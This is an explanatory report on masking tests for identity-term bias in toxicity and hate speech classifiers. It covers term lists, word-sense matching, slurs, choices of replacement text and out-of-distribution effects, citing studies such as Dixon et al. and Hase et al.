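# Masking tests for the influence of identity terms on toxicity and bias classifiers

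## Why classifiers react to identity terms, and what a masking test does

A masking test measures how much a text classifier's output depends on words that name a demographic group, such as "Muslim", "woman" or "Nigerian". The tester runs the classifier on a text, hides those words, runs it again and compares the two results. Researchers mostly use the test on classifiers that detect abusive or prejudiced language, because these classifiers have often flagged harmless sentences that merely mention a minority.

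### The classifiers and their output

A toxicity classifier scores how rude, abusive or hateful a text is. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as religion or sex. In this report, "toxicity classifier" includes hate speech classifiers except where the difference matters.

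A bias classifier checks whether a text expresses prejudice or a stereotype about a group. A toxicity classifier may pass "Women make poor engineers" because it contains no rude word, but a bias classifier should flag it. In the benchmark *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), the classifier has to decide whether a text is biased and which demographic categories it targets, and one text can target several.

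Most of these systems return a score between 0 and 1. Whoever uses the system picks a threshold and labels every text that scores at or above it "toxic". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it, and that researchers have often chosen their thresholds ad hoc and not reported them.

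The New York Times and Vox Media built Jigsaw's Perspective classifier into their comment systems, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day. It is also widely used in research, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers have used it to measure abuse in online debates, remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and grade what those models write. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026, but commercial moderation services and general-purpose language models prompted to act as classifiers are used for the same tasks.

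### How a group's name becomes a sign of abuse

The standard account of the problem comes from Jigsaw. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

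To find out why, Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms. An identity term is a word or phrase that names a demographic group, and one group usually has several. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) list "woman", "female" and "girl" for a single group, and also allow typical first names. Dixon and colleagues then compared how often each term occurs in toxic comments with how often it occurs in all comments. The table gives some of their figures and adds the ratio between the two.

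| Term | Toxic comments that contain it | All comments that contain it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

These percentages are easy to read the wrong way round. The 3% is the share of toxic comments that contain "gay", not the share of comments with "gay" that are toxic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

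P(toxic | term) = P(toxic) × P(term | toxic) / P(term)

In a held-out sample from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, then about 6 × 9.6%, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier using only the presence of this word would therefore be right more often if it labeled these comments "toxic" rather than "non-toxic".

A neural network also processes the rest of the comment, so in principle it could separate "I am a gay man" from an insult. But training only corrects a network where it makes errors, and with few harmless uses of "gay" in the data, there are few errors to correct. Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the affected terms appeared in toxic text no more often than an average word would. The spread of false positive rates across terms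 (the summed distance of each term's rate from the overall rate) fell by about 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce it. So the imbalance was a cause, though much of the spread remained after it was corrected.

The same pattern appears outside Wikipedia. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, ranked words by how strongly they are associated with the label "hateful" in data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets that were not collected by keyword search, because that practice builds in such associations. Averaged over the four platforms, the top ten words still included "white", "jews", "jew" and "women", along with "hate". A classifier they trained flagged the post "what have jews done to you?" as hateful.

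Labelled examples are probably not the only source of a classifier's reaction to identity terms. Many classifiers start from a language model that has already learned associations from general text, and the people who label the examples have stereotypes of their own. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups and then label posts about them. Participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave it for competence on an eight-point scale. This effect is small, but rebalancing the word counts would not remove it because it is in the labels themselves.

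### Harm in both directions

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier labels toxic, and a false negative is an abusive text that it lets through. If a site deletes everything that scores above the threshold, false positives on texts containing "gay" make it hard to discuss any topic that naturally involves the word, which often harms gay people most. The damage depends on how the site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a site where moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. There, the same fault could get comments containing "gay" published sooner and delay the others.

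Classifiers also miss hateful texts, a harm that gets less attention than false positives. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found group names among the words that contributed most to false positives. The same services missed between a third and three quarters of the hateful texts in a dataset of mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and often the usual group names. The auditors plausibly connect the two findings, because a classifier that relies on group names has little other evidence to use when abuse doesn't include them.

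Classifiers can also miss abuse because it names a group they do not associate with hate. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave language models hateful sentences identical except for the group named. One model, Hy4 Preview, flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but did not flag the same sentence about women, which its output described as personal dislike. Across all the hateful sentences, the model's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other six groups.

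Reducing the number of harmless comments a classifier wrongly flags can make it miss more toxic ones. *UNMASK* (2026) tested a debiasing method on Civil Comments, a large set of labelled online comments. The method was more accurate than the average of three alternatives on harmless comments about all eight identity groups, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points.

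### One masking test, step by step

Suppose a news site uses a toxicity classifier to hold back comments that score above 0.5, and a reader posts "My Muslim neighbours are arguing about parking again." In this invented example, the classifier scores the comment 0.71, so the site holds it back. A tester then masks the identity term, submits "My XXXX neighbours are arguing about parking again", and gets 0.32. The mask effect is the original score minus the masked score, 0.71 − 0.32 = 0.39. The label also changes because the two scores are on opposite sides of the threshold, which testers call a flip. With a threshold of 0.8, the mask effect would be the same, but there would be no flip because both scores would be below the threshold.

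Only one word changed, so that change caused the 0.39 difference in score. Removing "Muslim" may not account for all of it, because the classifier has probably never seen a sentence containing "XXXX" and may score one erratically.

A large mask effect does not always point to a fault. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "I hate women". This is hate speech, while "I hate oranges" is not, so a perfect hate speech classifier *should* change its output when the group is no longer named. In the comment about parking, by contrast, there is no obvious reason why the neighbours' religion should matter.

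A related test, the swap test, replaces one group's term with another's. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both sentences are ordinary English, which is an advantage over XXXX. But a swap test compares two groups, so if a classifier overreacts equally to "gay" and "lesbian", swapping one for the other shows no difference. Masking can detect this overreaction because it compares naming the group with naming no group. *COFT* (2026), a method for making language models' reasoning fairer, relies on masking for a similar reason, because a swap brings a new attribute into the text.

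### Why not just compare error rates?

The older way to look for this kind of unfairness is to collect texts about each group, have people label them, and compare the classifier's false positive and false negative rates across groups. This measures how often the classifier is wrong, which people directly care about. But it is expensive, and as Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit, it assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about different groups are equally hard to classify.

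The second assumption can fail badly. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap overstates the model's reaction to the word "Black", because 8 of the 13 errors were on slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test set contained such sentences only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that appeared in identical form for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

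Masking and swap tests avoid both assumptions because they compare each text with an altered version of itself. They also don't need labelled texts. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced a pronoun in each of a set of unlabelled online comments with the names of various controversial public figures. A toxicity classifier's score for the same comment varied by about 0.1 on average, depending on the name.

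These tests can detect only one cause of bias, the identity terms themselves. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) show this in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* with a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. The classifier gives each word a weight, so they could set the weights of all explicitly gendered words to zero. Swapping "she" for "he" then necessarily left the predictions unchanged, and masking the words would have done the same. But for most occupations the classifier still recognised men and women at different rates, because other words in the biographies correlate with gender. In their larger neural models, swapping gendered words and comparing recognition rates gave opposite results for a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, about which gender the classifier favoured.

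A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups and still react wrongly to their names. Garg and colleagues imagine two groups whose names never occur in the same contexts in the test data. The classifier could get every one of those texts right, and so have equal error rates, but go wrong whenever one group's name appears in the other's usual context. Error rates on the existing data would not reveal this, but a swap test would, and a masking test might. Neither approach can replace the other, because an error-rate gap shows that some group is getting worse treatment, while a masking test helps establish whether the group's name is the reason.

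### The four choices in every masking test

To extend the test from one sentence about parking to a whole classifier, the tester has to make four choices. The first is which terms to hide. "Muslim" is certainly one, but perhaps also "mosque" and "hijab", which point to the same group without naming it. The second is the replacement, which could be XXXX, nothing at all, a neutral noun such as "people", or new words from a language model. The masked score may differ for each. The third is the statistic. If hiding the term lowers one comment's score by 0.39 and raises another's by 0.39, the average mask effect is zero, the average of the absolute values is 0.39, and the number of flips depends on the threshold. The fourth is which changes to count as evidence of unfairness. Some changes are appropriate, since the score for "I hate Muslims" should fall when the group's name is hidden.

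## Choosing and finding the identity terms

To hide the identity terms in thousands of comments, a tester needs a list of terms and a rule for finding them in the text. Mistakes in either change the result. A term missing from the list stays in the masked text and can still affect the classifier's output, while a rule that matches too much also hides words that don't refer to people.

### Lists made by hand

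Early lists were short, such as Dixon and colleagues' list of 51 terms. Counting words makes a longer list easier to compile. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) analysed word frequencies in 450,000 online comments that human readers had labelled for the groups they mention, then reviewed the results by hand. They removed "surgery" from the list for transgender people because the word is common in comments about them but not specific to them.

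Without a strict check of this kind, a list fills up with words that are merely associated with a group. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) compiles lists for age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion, and its disability list includes "help", "problems", "alcohol" and "police". A tester who used that list would mask "police" in a comment about a burglary and attribute any change in the score to disability.

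### A lexicon that records word senses

*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) provides the largest list, a lexicon of 15,123 English entries in three categories: race, nationality and ethnicity; religion; and sexual orientation and gender identity. Klu and Sethi started from public sources such as United Nations population tables and the glossaries of LGBTQ organisations. Language experts then added plurals, common misspellings and combinations like "trans folks". The combinations make up two thirds of the lexicon, so it has far fewer distinct group names than entries. It records each term's group, whether the term is neutral or pejorative, and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity.

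To tell which meaning of a word like "black" a commenter intended, Klu and Sethi tried several matching rules on Civil Comments and compared the results with human readers' labels. The simplest rule looks for the letters of a term anywhere, so it finds "Indian" in "Indiana". Better rules compare whole words, or reduce each word to its dictionary form first. The strictest rule in the table also checks the grammar and keeps a term only if it describes a person, so it counts "black woman" but not "black car".

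| Matching rule | Race, nationality, ethnicity: false matches | Race, nationality, ethnicity: missed | Religion: false matches | Religion: missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters anywhere | 24,665 | 10 | 424 | 1,572 |
| Whole words, all variants | 4,523 | 27 | 206 | 804 |
| Dictionary forms | 4,079 | 32 | 197 | 1,298 |
| Dictionary forms, persons only | 2,764 | 586 | 164 | 1,571 |

For race, nationality and ethnicity, the check for persons removed about a third of the false matches, but it raised missed mentions from 32 to 586. Klu and Sethi concluded that plain word matching with a good lexicon is the most practical choice. They also noticed errors in the human labels, so some of the "false" matches may be correct.

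People disagree about what counts as an identity term. When Klu and Sethi asked annotators to mark such terms in 337 comments, agreement was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.76 when the annotators saw a program's suggestions, but some may simply have accepted whatever it highlighted.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can produce candidate terms for any group within minutes. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) uses term lists to count how often training texts mention each group, and its requirements for those terms also suit masking tests. Each term must be a correctly spelled label for the group or its members and must refer only to that group. The paper excludes proper names, compounds such as "male developer", and words linked to a group only by stereotype, such as "nurse" for women.

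They gave these rules to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, and asked it 15 times for 300 words per gender. After removing duplicates, they had 1,154 words for women and 1,358 for men, which covered about four fifths of an established reference list. But many of the words broke the rules, so a person still had to check them. Of the 324 most frequent pairs of male and female terms, the checker kept only 142. Of 100 suggestions per religion, the checker kept 75 for Islam and 18 for Buddhism. The checker rejected, for example, "European" as a word for Christians and "conservative" as a word for Jews.

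### Terms discovered from tweets

All these lists start from groups that somebody thought of. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) started from the classifier's output instead. They collected 73 million tweets posted in 2018 and 2019 from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and used Perspective to label each one toxic or non-toxic.

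For each country, they looked for words that were more common in the toxic tweets than in the others. For a word w, the statistic is

z(w) = (log-odds of w in toxic tweets − log-odds of w in non-toxic tweets) / standard error

The calculation also accounts for how common the word is in general, so that a rare word does not rank at the top just because it appears in two toxic tweets. Ordinary swear words still score high in all seven countries. To remove them, Ghosh and colleagues kept only words that were significantly more frequent in one country's toxic tweets than in a pool with equal numbers of toxic tweets from each country. This left between 260 words (Jamaica) and 666 words (India) per country. The Pakistani list included "muslims" and "journalism" alongside local terms of abuse.

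A word can be common in toxic tweets without raising their scores, for instance because it names the people the tweets insult. To find out which words affected the scores on their own, the researchers wrote 33 templates, most of them containing the word "person". Perspective's scores for these ranged from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". The researchers then replaced "person" with each noun or name on the lists and scored the sentences again.

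This is a masking test in reverse, with "person" as the neutral replacement. Ghosh and colleagues kept all 33 scores for each word instead of averaging the mask effects. Together, the scores form a curve that shows how the word's effect depends on how hostile the sentence already is. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into four types.

| Effect on the template scores | Examples from the Indian list |
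| --- | --- |
| Raised them, most of all in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, pakistani, women, jews, feminist |
| Raised them all to a very high level | morons, bastards, scum |
| Raised the low scores but had little effect on the high ones | terrorist, killer, corrupt, presstitute |
| Hardly changed them | journalist, wife, child, congi |

Ordinary group names moved the scores most in moderately toxic sentences, such as "I really dislike person", while strong insults raised scores in all sentences. The larger effect of group names in the middle may be partly arithmetic. Suppose a word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds from which a classifier computes its score. Adding 1.5 raises a score of 0.10 to 0.33, one of 0.40 to 0.75, and one of 0.80 to 0.95, so the middle score moves most. Adding 5, as a strong insult might, raises all three above 0.94. If this explanation is right, group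 names and insults could differ only in how much they add, and a masking test that uses only very mild or very hostile texts will find smaller effects than one that uses texts in between, even with the same classifier.

To check whether the clusters matched local opinion, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country except Jamaica, where they found no raters. Each word received five ratings on a scale from inoffensive to highly offensive. Indian raters found the words in the group-name cluster no more offensive than the words that hardly changed the scores, which supports the view that Perspective's scores were too sensitive to them. The Nigerian clusters mixed identity terms with insults. One contained "africans" and "feminist" alongside "maggot" and "junkie", and another grouped "nigerians" with "gangster" and "savage". The method narrows millions of words to a few hundred worth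 examining, but a person still has to judge each word.

It finds groups that a Western list of identity terms would probably lack. Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. A prayer for "muslims suffering out there" scored 0.67, which fell to 0.36 when "people" replaced "muslims".

Another experiment showed that training data alone is a poor guide to which terms belong on a list. Ghosh and colleagues trained their own classifier on comments in which they had replaced 120 of the discovered words with an "unknown" symbol. The classifier still treated texts with those words differently, and most measures of bias got slightly worse. This difference in treatment probably came from the language model they had built the classifier on.

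### UNMASK: searching for patterns

Other methods use the network's internal values to find terms that may bias it. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) uses attention entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its attention over the surrounding words when it processes a term. Low entropy suggests that the network has learned to rely on the term itself rather than its context.

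*UNMASK*, from August 2026, extends the search from single words to any surface pattern that a line of computer code can detect, such as "contains a word from this list" or "uses 'you' often". On Civil Comments it works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of comments without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that tests for it.
2. The program repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which reduced 1,695 proposals to 223.
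3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with the toxic or non-toxic label, provided that the association also holds in comments set aside for checking. The ten best patterns go on to the next step.
4. A screening test looks at comments that contain the pattern although their label contradicts it. If the classifier still predicts the label associated with the pattern unusually often, it may be relying on the pattern.
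5. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, a second language model checks the label, and the program measures how far the classifier's toxicity score has moved.

The last step is a masking test that uses generated text as the replacement. All ten patterns passed it. Six contained group names, which together covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset labels. Removing sexual orientation terms, for example, lowered the toxicity score of a classifier based on the language model BERT by 49 percentage points on average. Such figures are upper limits, because one rewrite often removed several patterns at once and may also have changed other things.

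Searching for single words would have been much less useful. When the researchers took the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity, they got ten insults and no group names. A pattern can pool several group names whose individual associations with toxicity are too weak to rank alongside insults like "idiot". Even so, *UNMASK* missed "male" and "female", so a tester who relied on it would leave out gender.

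It also lists insults among the shortcuts, and removing them had the largest effect, 67 points. But "stupid" and "idiot" are often the reason a comment is toxic. The search can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should.

### Words with several senses

Plain word matching masks "black" in "black coffee" and "straight" in "a straight answer". *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives the example of "redskin", a slur for Native Americans that also describes potatoes. Such false matches usually lower the measured influence, because a sentence about coffee scores low with or without the word. If 40 of 100 matched comments use "black" only as a colour, and the mask effect is zero in those 40 and 0.20 in the other 60, the average is 0.12.

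A matching rule that is too strict can also deflate the result. If it catches one mention of a group in a comment but misses another, the second mention stays in the masked text and can keep the score high. A rule loose enough to mask "black" in "black coffee" inflates the result only when the classifier reacts to the word there. That reaction is a real fault in the classifier, but the tester would wrongly count it as a reaction to a comment about Black people.

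### Several linked terms

Lohia uses the sentence "She is a Christian, who visits Church". Masking only "Christian" leaves "Church" in place, and either word may be enough to keep the score up. For example, if such a sentence scored 0.60 unmasked, 0.55 with either word masked, and 0.25 with both masked, masking one word at a time would show an effect of 0.05 for each, although the pair accounts for 0.35. Single-term masking therefore underestimates the influence of terms that can substitute for each other.

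Lohia compared changing one identity term at a time with changing several together in swap tests on a toxicity classifier. Single changes flipped the label of 3.1% of texts, and changing several together raised this to 4.4%. For nationality terms, the rate rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. Part of the increase comes from the counting method, because a text counts as flipped if any of its altered versions flips, so more versions mean more chances of a flip. A sentence with three terms and one substitute for each has three versions if only one term can change, but seven if combinations are allowed.

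In a masking test, the tester can avoid this problem by hiding all the terms at once and comparing a single pair of scores. It is still hard to decide which related words to hide. "Church" points to Christians, but it is also a building and a topic, and hiding every related word may remove what the comment is about, which inflates the measured influence. Klu and Sethi told their annotators not to mark "church", "temple" or "mosque", yet they also name "temple" as a candidate for a future version of the lexicon. The tester can run the test twice, once with the associated words hidden and once with them visible, and report both results.

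### Names and indirect references

A text can refer to a group without naming it. Fryer and colleagues deleted all listed keywords from 200 harmless comments about Islam, and human readers found that about 12% of the edited comments still referred to Islam. A comment about headscarves, for example, still refers to Islam without the keywords. In another comment, the abbreviation "JPFO" stood for an organisation of Jewish gun owners, so hiding only the word "Jews" would not have removed the reference to the group.

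Swaps can leave such traces too. Fryer and colleagues changed "transgender" to "cisgender" (not transgender) in comments about transgender people, but "cisgender athletes" still evokes the debate about transgender athletes, because people normally just write "athletes". In a sample of 20 comments, more than half still referred to transgender people after the swap. All these traces lower the measured influence, because the classifier can respond to the same group in both versions.

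Both keeping and masking personal names can distort the result. If the tester leaves "Abdul" in the text, the name may still suggest a Muslim, and the test may then understate the group's influence. But a name also identifies an individual, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found that toxicity scores vary with which public figure a comment names. Masking the names of controversial politicians would therefore overstate the influence of their group. Görge and colleagues exclude names because many are ambiguous. For example, "Markus" has Christian associations, but a man called Markus may not be a Christian.

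### Slurs

A slur both names a group and abuses it. Masking the slur removes the abuse along with the name, so the score should fall. A tester who attributes the whole drop to the mention of the group will overestimate its influence. Fryer and colleagues noticed that many comments in Civil Comments are toxic only because they contain a slur, so they tested only comments that at most 10% of readers had found toxic. This solves the problem for false positives, but it doesn't show how the classifier treats real abuse.

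If slurs are left off the list, they still name the group in the masked text, which reduces the effect of masking any other mention. It is better to give slurs their own category, as the labels in Klu and Sethi's lexicon allow. The lexicon marks 216 entries as pejorative, and 124 as both pejorative and neutral. For words with both labels, the list is not enough to tell whether a particular use is pejorative, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* points out that the answer may depend on whether the writer belongs to the group.

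A slur that the classifier does not recognize produces almost no mask effect. Ghosh and colleagues found that Perspective gave a score of 0.18 to a sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists. Replacing the word with "prostitutes in the press" raised the score to 0.71. A low mask effect for such a word means the classifier has missed the abuse, so the tester should not treat it as evidence of fairness.

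### Groups that nobody listed

If a group is missing from the list, the test gives no result for it, and an overall average may wrongly suggest that the classifier is unbiased. Even recent audits cover few groups. Wang and Song tested seven in November 2026. Klu and Sethi's lexicon is large but has no category for disability or age. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* identifies two other gaps: combinations of identities, and characteristics that only countries outside the United States protect by law. Discovering terms from data helps, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a search that finds no bias does not prove that there is none.

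The list may also include only some of a group's names. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) notes that the choice between "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats" can itself communicate bias. A test that masks only one of these words measures that word's effect on the classifier, which may be stronger or weaker than the effect of the others.

Uneven term lists also distort comparisons between languages. *Explain the Flag* (2026), a system that detects and explains hate speech, has 1,194 terms about ethnicity in its English vocabulary, 449 in French and 45 in Greek. If a tester masked texts using lists this unequal, many more mentions of ethnicity would probably stay visible in the Greek texts, and a Greek classifier could look less sensitive to ethnicity than an English one that behaves the same way.

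## What replaces the masked term

The result of a masking test depends on what replaces the identity term. The parking complaint, reworded to make the identity term a noun, illustrates the main options. In the second row, □ stands for the mask symbol, an entry in some language models' vocabularies that marks a missing word.

| Replacement | Resulting text | Compares Muslims with | Grammar and length |
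| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The next door are arguing about parking again. | No group | Broken, one word shorter |
| Mask symbol | The □ next door are arguing about parking again. | Something unnamed | A gap, same length |
| Placeholder | The [group] next door are arguing about parking again. | An unnamed group | Reads like a redacted text, about the same length |
| Neutral noun | The people next door are arguing about parking again. | No group | Normal, same length |
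| Another group's name | The Christians next door are arguing about parking again. | Another group | Normal, same length |
| Generated text | The students next door are arguing about parking again. | Whatever the language model writes | Usually normal, length can change |

### Grammar and meaning

Deleting the identity term breaks the sentence in the table but leaves the earlier version, "My Muslim neighbours are arguing about parking again", fluent. Replacing the term with a neutral noun works in the table's sentence but turns the earlier one into "My person neighbours". A single rule applied to thousands of comments will therefore leave some fluent and others broken, and the proportions can differ between groups because "women" is nearly always a noun, while "Muslim" is often an adjective. If the classifier reacts to bad grammar, the test may then show a difference between the two groups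 that has nothing to do with their names. Separate rules for nouns and adjectives reduce this risk.

The replacement also determines what the test measures. If a tester changes "I hate Muslims" to "I hate people", using a neutral noun, the score should fall. With a placeholder, as in "I hate [group]", the score should stay high if the classifier can interpret the placeholder, because the sentence still attacks a group. Testers need the neutral noun to check whether the classifier overreacts to any mention of a group. The placeholder is better for checking whether it reacts to Muslims in particular.

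An identity term can also be replaced with a more general word. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) did this in hate speech data using WordNet, a dictionary database that files each word under broader terms. "Muslim" might become "believer" and, a few steps further up, "person". In a Twitter dataset with a small vocabulary, broader words that also occurred in the data were hard to find. A tester faces the same difficulty, because a broader word missing from the classifier's training data is hardly better than XXXX.

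### The out-of-distribution problem

If none of a classifier's training texts contained XXXX or the mask symbol, a text that contains either is out-of-distribution, and nothing in the classifier's training determined how it should score that text.

As Balkır and colleagues point out, a masked sentence is normal input for the original BERT but not for a classifier made from it. BERT learned English by filling in mask symbols. Developers turn it into a toxicity classifier by training it further on labelled comments, which is called fine-tuning, and these comments contain no mask symbols. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, think that fine-tuned models probably lose what they learned about the symbol. Even before fine-tuning, such models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of a text masked.

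Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people misread the results of masking tests. People expect a word's measured importance to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. If the data never contained the mask symbol, the masked score depends largely on the classifier's design, its training settings and the random numbers from which training started. The paper rejects, for a single trained classifier, the older argument that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text was strange. The tester replaced a word, and that replacement caused the score to change.

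One example is a BERT classifier that rates single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word in a text always leaves a lone mask symbol, so each word's importance is its score minus the symbol's score, which is the same for every word. Suppose the classifier gives "awful" a negativity score of 0.90. If the symbol scores 0.30, the word's importance is 0.60. If training from another random starting point gives the symbol a score of 0.70, the importance is 0.20, even though the two classifiers may agree on every real word. In a whole comment, the surrounding words also influence the masked score, so this random variation should matter less, but it is also harder to notice.

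The error can also be systematic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study "missingness bias", a shift towards one class when parts of the input are missing. An image classifier in their experiments correctly detected a brain tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class c before and after masking:

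bias = Σ q(c) × ln( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of original inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, q(c) is the share after random masking, and a bias of zero means no shift. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 8% of comments, but only 5% after the tester masks random words. The bias is then only about 0.007, even though the number of flags has fallen by more than a third, and the same shift would inflate the mask effect of "Muslim". The bias grows with the share of the input that is missing, so hiding one word in a long comment should cause less bias.

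### Which replacements disturb a classifier least?

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding how two sentences relate logically. They trained ten copies of each model on each task, each from a different random starting point. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and measured how far accuracy fell. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference between them had to come from the replacement.

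The two best methods were replacing the removed tokens with the mask symbol and using a setting inside the network that makes it ignore them. The better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than having the network ignore them, and replacing their internal values with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask symbol. The worst method, which averaged the classifier's outputs over words that BERT suggested for the gaps, was often more than 10 points behind the best.

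That last result is surprising, because BERT's suggestions should produce the most natural texts. Accuracy probably depends on more than how unnatural the text is. If BERT replaces "dull" with "great" in a film review, the text is fluent but the classifier gets it wrong. The experiment also removed at least a fifth of each text, while a masking test often hides a single word.

An outside auditor has fewer options because the "ignore" setting requires access to the network, and a commercial service may treat a typed mask symbol as ordinary characters.

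### Training on masked texts

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in the training data. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label both times. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on full texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

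Training on masked texts also changed how important words seemed to be. On a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal would lower the classifier's confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 73 points in an ordinary classifier and 48 points in one trained on masked texts. The drop was also smaller for the classifier trained on masked texts on the other four datasets in the comparison. Part of the ordinary classifier's drop was therefore probably a reaction to unfamiliar input, although the other classifier had also been trained to work with fewer words.

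Madsen and colleagues refined the method and applied it to 16 datasets. They mask half of the texts in every batch, each at a random rate between 0% and 100%, and leave the other half unchanged. To check whether masked texts have become normal input for the network, they record its internal values on randomly masked texts and calculate how unusual the values for a new masked text are. Very unusual values show that there is a problem, but the check cannot prove that there is none.

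Training on randomly masked text poses an extra difficulty for hate speech classifiers, because each masked copy keeps the original's label. If masking hides "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims", the classifier learns that "I hate □" is hateful. With enough such examples, the mask effect of identity terms will shrink because the classifier has learned to label text as hateful without the target's name. Also, only the developer can retrain the classifier in use, so an auditor who trains a copy gets results that apply only to that copy.

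Developers can also remove the identity terms from both the training texts and the texts to be classified, which is the simplest baseline in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). Texts without the terms are then normal input, but the classifier never receives the terms, so there is nothing left to test. The paper's own method keeps them and adds a penalty during training:

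loss = classification error + α × Σ (importance of each identity term)²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, a term's importance is the change in the prediction when the term is masked. A classifier trained this way will tend to do well on a masking test that uses the same replacement, because training directly minimised what the test measures. The tester needs a different replacement for an independent check.

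Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's output without changing the classifier. Their method, MCal, replaces the raw class scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected predictions for masked inputs match the classifier's predictions for the full inputs as closely as possible. They tested it on medical data, including exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it often reduced the bias caused by masking more than retraining did.

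A tester who uses MCal should fit it on texts with random words masked. Fitting it on texts with identity terms masked will pull the masked scores towards the original ones and erase the effect the test is supposed to measure. MCal also needs the raw class scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

### Generated text and its critics

A language model can fill the gap with plausible text, which seems to avoid the problem of giving the classifier an unnatural sentence. People can also read the generated sentences and judge whether they make sense, which Balkır and colleagues count as a major advantage. The best-known method, input marginalization, weights the classifier's score for each suggested word by the probability that BERT gives the word. It did worst in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

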